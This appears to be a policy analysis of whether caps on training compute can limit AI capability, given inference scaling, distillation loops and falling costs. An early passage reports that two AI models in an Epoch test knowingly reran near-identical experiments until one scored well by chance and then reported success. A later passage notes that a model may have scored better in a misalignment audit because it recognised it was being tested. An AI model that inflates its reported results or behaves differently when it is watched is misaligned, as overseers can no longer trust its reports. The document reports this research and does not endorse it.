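Mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, but AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test of this kind that Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for post-training a model, and compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

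On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time the part of the method that counted achieved only 15%. That 15% seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nonetheless reported success. They had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and the transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Selecting the best run in this way can make a useless method look good. A larger budget makes the error worse, because the best of 100 runs will usually overstate a method's true performance by more than the best of ten.

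Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, fell short of the human method's published results even though their training data probably included the method, so lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments.

Most of the compute in this test went to experiments. If the GPUs were H100s running at half speed, 3,000 hours would amount to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, almost 600 times what the example model would use to process 50 million tokens. MIRI's draft treaty would class those experiments as training because they adjust a model's parameters, but they are too small to reach the treaty's thresholds. The result is therefore weak evidence about pure inference scaling. It also covers only one task at one budget, so it can't show whether 30,000 hours would have been enough.

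An older test, *ResearchGym* (2026), tracked performance over time as an agent based on GPT-5 worked on five machine-learning research tasks, with one GPU and up to 24 hours for each run. Performance levelled off after about nine hours. The agent beat the methods it had been given in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the human researchers' own solution. That success would matter more than the 14 failures to a user who could afford many runs and recognise the good one.

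Tasks that depend on judgement seem harder still. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its earlier collection, including designing new tests of AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they continued to improve rapidly on tasks that a program can check. A bigger inference budget probably helps less with judgement, because a model that can't recognise a useful test gains little from producing more tests.

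### Testing a model against a ceiling

A government that wants to prohibit models above some level of capability, and tests each new model before release, has to decide how many tokens the model may use during the test. AISI's time horizons show how much the result depends on this choice. Suppose the limit were an 80% chance of success on security tasks that take an expert eight hours. At 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models would have a horizon of about two hours and would be allowed. At 50 million tokens, their horizon would be 14 hours, far over the limit. If the horizon grows as a power of the token budget between those two points, the models would reach the limit at about 21 million tokens, which is well within the reach of an ordinary user.

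Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that rules aimed at individual models become less effective as more of the capability gains come from outside the model, through extra inference, better scaffolds or restricted assets that a user might add. A test of the model alone on a small inference budget leaves all of these out.

AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest that gives a reliable result, which it judges by whether the model has stopped solving new tasks. This works for HealthBench, where the plateau comes early and costs almost nothing to find. On the security tasks, none of the ten models had plateaued at 50 million tokens. A regulator who can't afford to go further has to extrapolate, and two reasonable extrapolations can be far apart, as the o3 example shows.

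A ceiling for tasks like these therefore has to specify a budget, such as the most that a serious attacker might spend. Even then, a pass doesn't stay valid for long. If prices fall fourfold each year, as Ord estimated, a test that costs $1,000 today would cost about $60 in two years, and an attacker with $1,000 could then use 16 times as many tokens as the tester did. Regulators can repeat the test as prices fall, but they can't withdraw a model that the developer has already let people download.

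## How much of recent progress is due to inference

When a tester gives one model more tokens and its score rises, the extra inference compute is clearly the cause. It is harder to tell why a new model beats last year's, because its pre-training, post-training, algorithms and usual token budget may all have changed at once. The cause matters for a training cap. If the gain came from more post-training, a cap that counts post-training might have prevented it, but if it came from using more compute each time people run the model, the cap would have made no difference. If better algorithms produced the gain, the cap gets weaker every year even when nobody uses more compute for inference.

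Progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, traces this change to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement only in late 2025, which many people attribute to AI agents helping with the research. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was instead late to adopt the change that had sped up OpenAI's models, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. But reasoning models brought both extra training and longer answers, so the timing doesn't separate their effects.

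### Ord's split for one pair of models

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), separated them for a single pair of Anthropic models. The reasoning model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord assumed that Anthropic had trained it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many people call 3.6. Using Epoch AI's test data, Ord plotted 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a trend line through them. If R(n) is the score on that line at n tokens, and the older model scored S with n₀ tokens, the whole gain at a longer length n₁ splits into two parts:

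R(n₁) − S = [R(n₀) − S] + [R(n₁) − R(n₀)]

The table gives both gains in percentage points. The first bracket is the gain at equal reasoning length, which Ord credits to reinforcement learning, and the second is the gain from reasoning for longer.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
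| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH the longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens, and on GPQA Diamond more than ten times. An earlier analysis from Epoch AI credited training and longer reasoning about equally, based on a comparison of the older model with 3.7 when its thinking mode was off. Even in that mode, 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Ord's trend line corrects for this difference in length. A straight line can't fit scores near 0% or 100%, so Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain at equal length was still much the smaller part of the total improvement.

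The split between training and inference depends on which change is counted first. Ord measured the benefit of longer reasoning on the model that had learned to reason at length, and had no measurement of the older model with 30 times its usual tokens. If those extra tokens would have raised the older model's MATH score by only five points, counting inference first would attribute five of the 34 points gained to inference and 29 to training. Most of the gain needed both changes, because reinforcement learning taught the model to use the extra tokens.

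A cap on training would not necessarily have prevented most of the gain, because the training needed took little compute. Ord says that developers could at first multiply their reinforcement learning by 10 or even 100 before doubling total training compute, which means it used about 1% to 10% as much compute as pre-training. For a model pre-trained with close to 10^24 FLOP, that is 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty. A cap can therefore count this training and still allow it. Some developers now use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so a cap that counts both would prevent more of the reinforcement learning.

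Ord's numbers cover one company's first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Ord would have liked to compare successive generations of reasoning models, but outsiders have access only to the released models, and newer releases also benefit from better data and other improvements. These improvements would show up as gains at equal length and make reinforcement learning look more effective than it was.

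A gain that depends on inference in one model can count as a training gain in the next. A developer can train the next model on answers that the current one reached through long reasoning, and the next model may then reach them with far fewer tokens.

### Larger tasks also use more compute

In February 2026 Redwood Research argued that inference costs have risen partly because models are doing longer jobs, so the rise alone doesn't show that developers are buying better results with more compute. Redwood therefore measures a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work, and counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from raising this fraction.

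Suppose an engineer charges $100 an hour, and an old and a new model can each do a job that takes the engineer an hour for $2. On longer jobs, the new model still costs $2 per hour of the engineer's time. The old model is already at its limit, so each doubling in job length takes it eight times as much inference, a figure Redwood suggests for work that is easy to check.

| Length of job for a person | Engineer's fee | New model | Old model |
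|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $2 (2%) | $2 (2%) |
| 2 hours | $200 | $4 (2%) | $16 (8%) |
| 4 hours | $400 | $8 (2%) | $128 (32%) |
| 8 hours | $800 | $16 (2%) | $1,024 (128%) |

The new model's cost per task rises from $2 to $16 but stays at 2% of the engineer's fee, so by Redwood's measure nothing has changed. Looking only at spending per task would suggest that the model needed eight times the inference to improve. The old model's cost rises much faster and ends up above the fee.

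An absolute limit on inference per task would treat these cases alike. With a limit of $20, a user could still spend $16 to get the old model to do a two-hour job, at four times the normal share of human cost, but couldn't spend $80 to have the new model do a 40-hour job, though that is only 2% of the engineer's $4,000. If the two-hour job were writing a software exploit and the 40-hour job were moving a company's accounts to a new system, the limit would stop the less dangerous one. A rule based on Redwood's distinction would require estimating how long each task takes a person.

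Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger jobs at a similar share of human cost. It thinks some advances were exceptions, probably including those behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the charts in the article use invented data. A reader's comment under the article suggests testing the claim by checking whether inference costs double faster than the length of the tasks that models can do.

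Redwood wants to know whether AI progress can continue at an affordable price, while a regulator has to consider what a capped model could do at any price someone would pay. No company would pay $1,024 for work that an engineer does for $800, but an attacker who can't hire an engineer might.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pre-training loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a limit that would measure how well training had worked instead of how much compute it took. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by pre-training loss, the average error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. In its usual form,

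loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 40%, its loss would be 0.92. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity, e^loss, which here is 2.5.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage of the proposal, in which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

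That level may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range in about two and a half months and reach its bottom in four.

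The flat stretch before 2026 supports part of Ord's argument. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. But Ord also wrote in 2025 that the scaling of pre-training had stalled. Pre-training has since begun to improve quickly again, so Ord's shares of progress can't be assumed to hold for 2026. Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement, which used only code from OpenAI's own codebase.

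One advantage of limiting loss rather than training compute is that the limit doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a compute cap becomes ten times looser. But neither kind of limit restricts inference, and a loss limit also doesn't cover post-training.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The table compares some of the figures, as reported by 机器之心, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

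| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so the first four losses can't be compared with the last three. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan concluded that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

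These figures show that a measure taken after pre-training misses large later gains, but not how much of those gains came from reinforcement learning and how much from inference. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 include the benefit of both. Neither Claude 3.5 nor 3.6 was a reasoning model, so the 2.9 points between them probably came mostly from better post-training. The next 7.6 points separate 3.6 from 3.7, the two models that Ord studied. Their equal loss is consistent with Ord's assumption that both began from the same pre-trained model, but doesn't prove it.

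Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast capability rises when loss stays the same. Ivanov used 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other data, which makes it less likely that using code badly distorted OpenAI's curve.

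If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds, especially once a limit leaves post-training and inference as the only ways to improve. The 6.9 points include gains from both, so they are an upper bound on how much inference contributed at fixed loss in these models, but not an estimate of it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's pre-trained models into an AI that outperforms the best human researchers. They would still welcome a limit on pre-training perplexity as part of a larger set of rules, but they worry that developers could cheat. A model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable, and a developer might find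 subtler tricks that auditors would miss.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards smaller pre-trained models with much heavier reinforcement learning. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the larger ones showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit.

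### Leading models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic disclosed at the same time that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. The compute figures include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The largest models may be exceptions, however, and a commenter in the same thread guesses that the Mythos and Fable models took more than 10^26 FLOP.

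California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, so some of the most capable models in the world fall below it. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. Such a developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, which isn't counted in the total for a single run. The cap in MIRI's draft is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, so the disclosure doesn't show that a model trained within that cap could compete.

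It also doesn't show how much of these models' performance comes from inference, since a model trained with little compute may use a lot or a little at deployment. It does show how better algorithms loosen a cap. MIRI estimates that they cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would match one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today, with no increase in inference. If extra inference could replace another factor of 100 in training compute, and the two effects multiplied, the capped model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^27 FLOP today. A regulator who lowered the cap to allow for inference would still have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

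The disclosure also affects estimates of the exchange rate between training and inference. Anthropic says that outsiders usually overestimate its training compute, and the 2026 exchange rates depend on outside estimates. If those estimates are too high mainly for the most heavily trained models, extra inference made up for a smaller gap in training compute than it seemed to.

### Experiments that could settle the question

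Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could easily do a better analysis, because they have the pre-trained models. A developer could train several versions of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then run them all at the same range of token budgets. The version with no reinforcement learning would need a fair way to use its tokens, such as repeated sampling with a majority vote. The developer could measure the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing versions at equal budgets, and the effect of inference by comparing budgets for one version. Some of the gain would probably appear only when both increased, and the developer should report that part separately. Repeating the experiment with the next pre-trained model, and publishing the training compute for each stage, would show the contribution of better pre-training and algorithms.

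Running last year's model with this year's token budget would also help in judging a cap. Suppose last year's model scored 40% with the usual token budget of the time, and this year's scores 70% with ten times as many tokens. If last year's model reaches 65% with the extra tokens, most of the improvement was possible without new training, and a cap would have prevented little of it. If it reaches only 45%, most of the improvement depended on changes to the model. A cap could have blocked any changes that required more training compute, but not those that came from better algorithms.

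## Using inference to train the next model

Developers can also spend extra inference compute before they release a model. They run an existing model at length on many problems, keep its best answers, and train a new model to produce answers of that quality directly. Then they repeat the process with the new model. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, where amplification is the extra inference and distillation is the training that captures its results. Repeating the process can produce a more capable model than one training run would, and some ways of counting training compute leave out most of the compute it uses.

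### Paying once instead of for every answer

Suppose the 90-billion-parameter example model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. If a program can check the answers, a user needs 100 attempts on average, or about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP per solved problem. The next user with a similar problem needs the same amount of compute again.

A developer could instead use 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP to solve 100,000 such problems, then train the model on one correct solution to each. That training covers a billion tokens and takes only 5 × 10^20 FLOP. If the training worked perfectly, the new model would solve similar problems on the first attempt, with a hundredth of the compute. After a little over 100,000 answers, the developer would have saved as much compute as it spent on the solutions and the training, and each later answer would add to the savings. The new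 model could also start on harder problems that the old one almost never solved.

Most of the compute in this example goes to inference. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so a developer who keeps one attempt in k uses about k/3 times as much compute for generation as for training. If k is 100, generation takes about 33 times as much.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind showed in 2017 that such a loop can improve a model a great deal. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go with no human games to copy. Its single neural network took in a board position and produced a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of how likely the current player was to win. The network's parameters were random at first, so its moves were random too.

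The program amplified this network with tree search. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed a line of play from the current position until it reached a position that the search had not yet examined. The network evaluated that position, and the program used the result to update the average value of every move on the way there. At each branch, the simulation picked the move with the highest

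Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of earlier visits. The search therefore began with the moves the network favoured but shifted to others if those turned out badly. Each move's share of the visits gave a new set of probabilities, π, which were usually much better than the network's own.

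In each round the program played 25,000 games against itself, using search for both sides. It recorded the search probabilities π for each position and the eventual winner z, which was +1 or −1. DeepMind then trained the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The first part makes the network better at predicting the winner. The second makes its immediate choice of move more like the choice it would reach after 1,600 simulations. A new network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 trial games against the current one.

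After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee in a match by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. With search, this network reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and Ord puts the best human players in the low 3,000s.

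Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that beat the European champion using search and 176 graphics processors. Training had given a single pass through the network almost as much skill as the older program had with search. But search still added 2,130 points to the new network, so the loop didn't remove the need for inference during play.

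Almost all the compute went to inference. If the average game lasted 200 moves, 29 million games with 1,600 simulations per move required about 9 × 10^12 network evaluations. If training on a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating it, the 3.1 million training batches of 2,048 positions were equivalent to about 2 × 10^10 evaluations. By this rough estimate, self-play took about 500 times as much compute as the training updates.

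Ord divides 29 million games by 25,000 and gets about 1,160 rounds. Some rounds may have used the same network, because a new network had to win a trial before replacing the old one, but the number is still far higher than in any of the published language model tests described below.

### What Go supplies

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into the program. The most important item was the exact rules, which let the program work out the position after any sequence of moves and score any finished game. Even in Go, scoring took some care, because human scoring is unclear if players stop before they have settled the boundaries of their territory. The team therefore used a stricter scoring method during training, so that every game had a definite winner and no loss was scored as a win.

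Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an endless supply of new positions and an opponent that was always about as strong as itself. A language model needs a source of problems that are hard enough to teach it something but not so hard that it never succeeds. Most useful tasks also lack a reliable score. A program can't determine whether a business plan is good, and if another model judges it, the next model may learn to write plans that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are good.

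### The loop with language models

Formal mathematics comes closest to Go, because the proof checker Lean applies exact rules. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop that ByteDance built with Lean. The model proposed one proof step at a time while a tree search explored the alternatives. In each round, the system ran about ten million searches over some three million problems and trained the model on steps from the successful proofs. The team left out steps to which the model already gave a high probability. They also left out steps to which it gave a very low probability, because those were mostly needlessly complicated.

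Progress still stalled after several rounds because the model had settled into a few kinds of proof. The team then had the best model solve all the old problems again. The new proofs were usually shorter, and the team kept only their most useful steps and trained a fresh copy of the original pre-trained model on them. The fresh copy did worse at first but overtook its predecessor after more rounds.

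The previous version of the 7-billion-parameter prover had solved 73.0% of the Lean problems in miniF2F. The new version reached 82.4%, and one with 32 billion parameters reached 86.1%. Adding Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan the proofs raised this to 95.1%, but that gain came from more inference with another model, not from the loop. All these scores count problems solved over many attempts, so they don't show how much single attempts improved. *OptProver* (2026), a similar system, did get better at solving problems in a single attempt. Its largest gain came in the first round, and later rounds added less as the remaining problems got harder.

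Outside formal proof, the results depend heavily on which answers the developer keeps. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) ran five rounds of self-improvement training on a 4-billion-parameter model with grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems. Zhang compared several rules for choosing which solutions to keep. The table gives accuracy on separate test problems.

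| Solutions kept for training | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Those matching the majority answer | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Those with the right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Those with the right answer and sound steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The strictest rule used a program to recompute the arithmetic and look for contradictions. It rejected about 34% of the solutions with right answers, and it was the only one of these rules under which accuracy was still rising in the fifth round. The study was small and used an easy benchmark. Zhang also limited test answers to 2,048 tokens, which is tight for a reasoning model, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish within the limit.

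Learning to solve problems that a model could hardly ever solve before is a harder test. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B for three rounds and tested it on 22 AIME problems that it had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Self-training improved its success rate on none, one or two of these problems, depending on which of three forms was used. Training on solutions from a stronger teacher, gpt-oss-120b, improved it on 8 to 11. Self-training also made the model stop reliably solving 88 to 106 of 1,163 other problems, compared with eight apparent losses in a model that had no training.

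Chance produced apparent gains too. Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time. In the second test, it solved seven of the 25 AIME problems that it had never solved in the first. A study without this comparison could have reported these gains as new abilities.

These results suggest that self-training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it can already sometimes do. But each round used only 256 problems, and the self-training methods did little to amplify the model. One took a majority vote over eight attempts, while ByteDance's system ran millions of searches. A loop can only teach a model what its amplified version can do, so these methods left the model little to learn.

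Two other studies in 2026 found gains with less outside help. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, only the names of topics. The model wrote its own problems and solutions, then discarded problems it always got right and any whose answer changed when it solved them again or reworded them. A copy of the model that could see the solutions then taught the version that couldn't. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose by 10.2 percentage points, which the team attributes to better use of abilities the model already had. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) added a trained verifier to the loop after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. The model improved further and kept part of the gain when it later worked without the verifier.

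As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory make the full loop work for language models, although OpenAI had reportedly used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. Ord warned that the loop might plateau early, need a larger model at each step, or take years of engineering. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero has some parts of the loop, but it made the model's answers longer rather than turning long reasoning into short answers.

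### Cheaper inference

In the MIRI fellowship analysis, Ruiloba Portilla also looked for signs that developers could run such a loop. One sign is that models have fewer parameters relative to the best number for their training compute. That ratio has fallen by about 42% per year, halving every 15 months, while developers have trained on correspondingly more text. Smaller models need less compute to produce synthetic data.

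The other sign is falling prices. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The median cost of running the index at a fixed level fell 73-fold per year, but this estimate is very uncertain. Averaging the levels with more weight on the tighter fits gives 32,000-fold per year, mainly because o1 was so expensive. Leaving out the level most affected by o1 gives 27-fold.

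These rates are far higher than the fourfold annual fall Ord estimated, partly because they include every improvement in the models. Smaller model size explains little of the fall, because at equal training compute, having 0.58 times as many parameters makes each token only about 1.7 times cheaper.

The figures show that a loop is becoming affordable, but not that anyone is running one. Developers would make models smaller and cheaper anyway to serve customers, and neither trend shows where training data came from. The price trend is also for a fixed level of performance. To improve its best model, a developer needs answers better than that model normally gives, which cost much more than answers at last year's level. Better evidence would be a developer's record of how much synthetic data each model was trained on, which model generated it, and how performance changed from one round to the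 next.

### Whose compute is it?

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind divide the compute behind a distilled model into three parts: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce outputs for the student. Most policies count only the first, but the other two can be large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The 2023 US executive order did not count the compute used to generate such data.

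Ord reads EU law as counting inference during training, so a developer that ran the loop on a large scale would cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the teacher model or the reward models that judge the answers. They also exclude the generation of any publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

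The differences add up over several rounds. Suppose a developer trains the 90-billion-parameter model on 1.8 trillion tokens, which takes just under 10^24 FLOP. This model then generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, using 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer keeps the best 1%. A second model of the same size starts from random parameters and trains on those 100 billion tokens plus 1.7 trillion tokens of ordinary text. It then generates data for a third model, and so on. The table shows each model's compute under three counting methods, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

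| Model | Its own training run | Plus its private synthetic data | The whole chain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Third | 1.0 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| Fifth | 1.0 | 2.8 | 12.2 |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP on the student's own training run would allow all five models. If the cap also counted private synthetic data, as the Commission does, it would block the second model. But the Commission's method would put the fifth model at 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than a quarter of the EU threshold, even though the chain of models leading to it had used more than 10^25 FLOP. Publishing the synthetic data would lower the count to 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

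The EU total does build up if each model starts from the previous one's parameters, because the Commission then counts the compute used to train those parameters. On these figures, the fifth model in such a chain would be the first to exceed 10^25 FLOP. A developer can avoid this by starting afresh each time, and ByteDance's team had already found that restarting from the original model improved performance.

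The definition of training in MIRI's draft treaty, read literally, excludes generating data with a finished model in a separate job, because that job changes no parameters. When generation and parameter updates alternate within one program, as in R1-Zero's training, an inspector could reasonably count both. Two developers who did the same work could therefore get very different training compute totals depending on how they organised it.

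Even a complete count may come too late under EU law. According to Ord, the EU's duties apply only once a developer places the model on the European market. A company could run many rounds internally before then, and outsiders might not learn how capable its best model had become.

The draft treaty lets people keep using models from before the ban, and these could also serve as teachers. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that a student would learn more from such a teacher than from its own answers. For example, anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about four times as much compute as the proposed cap allows, and use it to write training data for a smaller model.

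Counting the teacher's training compute towards the student's total would close this gap, but any model trained on R1's answers would then exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, even a tiny one trained on a single chip. Developers would also have to know which model generated each piece of their training data, and a growing share of the text on the internet comes from unidentified models.

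## Proposals to cap or count inference

Under a training cap, people can still run a capped model for as long as it helps them. Several writers have proposed limiting that use too, or counting it when a regulator decides which rules apply to a model. The proposals range from one that would affect only systems running on about 100,000 AI chips to one that, read literally, would cover a chatbot answer of a few paragraphs.

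### Aguirre's two caps

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes two hard limits on AI computation to prevent the development of superintelligence. No more than 10^27 FLOP could contribute to any AI output, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments could change both numbers later. Companies would also have to report the compute used to train and run any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. They would begin with quarterly estimates and eventually attach a cryptographically signed total to every output.

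The first limit covers more than training, because Aguirre's accounting rules count a model's training compute toward each of its outputs. A developer who used 9 × 10^26 FLOP for training would have 10^26 left for any one answer. But an example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* applies the 10^27 FLOP limit to training alone. In that version, only the speed limit would restrict the use of a finished model.

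Aguirre wants the caps to keep AI from becoming too powerful and from operating too quickly. Computation suits a hard limit because regulators with good counting rules can measure it with little ambiguity, and because large amounts of it require scarce chips that only a few companies design and make. The limits would also apply regardless of the software a developer used. Aguirre wants chipmakers to build some of the controls into the hardware.

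In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre calls a compute limit a somewhat blunt tool. Unless governments set it quite low, it probably wouldn't stop an AI powerful enough to cause severe disruption. The plan therefore adds licensing and strict liability, which would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI pay for any harm it did, even if they were not at fault. Developers could avoid strict liability by using no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow.

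Aguirre admits several drawbacks. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 30% a year, so the caps would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually single chips. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given result in image recognition by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate for five years, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would then allow what takes about 10^29 FLOP today, and Aguirre concedes that such a cap would not stay useful for long. Aguirre also expects objections about privacy, surveillance and governments' added control over computing.

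### What the caps would allow

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion FLOP/s, so reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 100,000 of them at full speed. At that rate, the 90-billion-parameter example model could write about 550 million tokens per second, enough for 5.5 million chains of thought at 100 tokens per second each. Running the model would use 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times its training compute, in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days.

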